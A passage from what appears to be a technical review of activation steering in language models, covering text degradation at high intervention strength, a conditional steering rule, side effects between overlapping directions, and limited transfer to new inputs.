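Some weaknesses probably affect the whole class, and the best supported is that strong interventions damage the text. In Wu and colleagues' tests, larger strengths made the models worse at following instructions, whichever kind of vector was added. In Braun and colleagues' tests, the steered summaries contained invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that don't appear in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Steering towards toxicity had no effect on the summaries at moderate strengths, probably because of the models' safety training, and at high strengths it often produced loops of toxic words instead of toxic summaries.

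Interventions other than constant vectors also have this problem. Clamping in *Thinking Leakage* and capping in Meek and colleagues' experiments also led to degenerate text, and strong changes to the weights reduced coherence in *Why Steering Works*. In each case, the likely reason is that the later layers learned to work with the activations the model normally produces and work badly on very different ones.

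Any operation in the class can damage the text if it moves the activations far enough from their usual values. This description fits the whole class better than "damage at high strength" because some operations, such as zeroing an attention head, have no adjustable strength. Operations may still differ in how far they have to move the activations to achieve a given effect.

Braun and colleagues tested one rule that was meant to avoid unnecessary changes. With μ for the midpoint between the average positive and the average negative activation, and v for the difference between these averages, the position of an activation h along the steering direction is

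$$\kappa(h) = \frac{2\,(h-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

κ is −1 at the negative average and 1 at the positive average. At each token, the rule added the vector only if κ was at most 1, so it left unchanged any activation that already showed more of the property than the average positive example. In Gemma 3 4B, the rule reduced the damage to the summaries but also weakened the control. On news articles, for example, the damage from sentiment steering fell by 0.05 and its effect by 0.12, though the effect varied widely. So the trade-off between control and quality persisted when the change depended on the activation. But the rule only switches a constant vector on and off, so it is a limited test of what other operations could do.

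One possible exception is work by Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, that used sparse autoencoders to stop models from writing regular expressions in code. No competing method both controlled the model's output better and preserved more of its ability. A narrow target like this may be easier to change without side effects than the tone of a whole text.

### Side effects and transfer

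Any operation can also have side effects on other behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that steering Qwen 3 32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment didn't make them noticeably more toxic. They found no clear side effects between most of the other properties they measured.

The geometry gives a reason to expect such effects from non-additive operations too. Suppose again that (1, 0) is the direction for positive sentiment and (0.6, 0.8) the direction for politeness. A polite text has the activation (0.6, 0.8), so its component along the politeness direction is 1. Removing the sentiment component, or clamping it to zero, leaves (0, 0.8), which reduces the politeness component to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Whenever two directions overlap, changing the component along one also changes the component along the other, unless the method compensates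 for it.

Effects on capabilities also vary in size among non-additive methods. Activation capping left Lu and colleagues' benchmark scores intact, while one non-linear method in Wehner and colleagues' survey reduced capabilities more than a linear one did. These results don't support a general claim that activation engineering preserves capabilities, or that it reduces them.

Methods across the class probably also transfer poorly to new kinds of text, because researchers fit nearly all of them to a sample. The best evidence for constant vectors is that Tan and colleagues found they worked less well when the prompts changed. The best evidence for a non-additive method is that activation capping thresholds don't carry over from English to other languages. More flexible methods could transfer even less well because they have more parameters to fit.

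It is much less clear whether other operations backfire on individual inputs as often as constant vectors do, because none of the evaluations in this section counted such cases for other operations. A non-additive operation can still backfire. In the example with two types of question, the behaviour requires a high x on one type and a low x on the other, so clamping x to a single value fails on one of them. If x starts at 0, clamping it to 3 changes the first type as intended and moves the second the wrong way. The change that worked in that example succeeded because it depended on y, the number that distinguished the two types.
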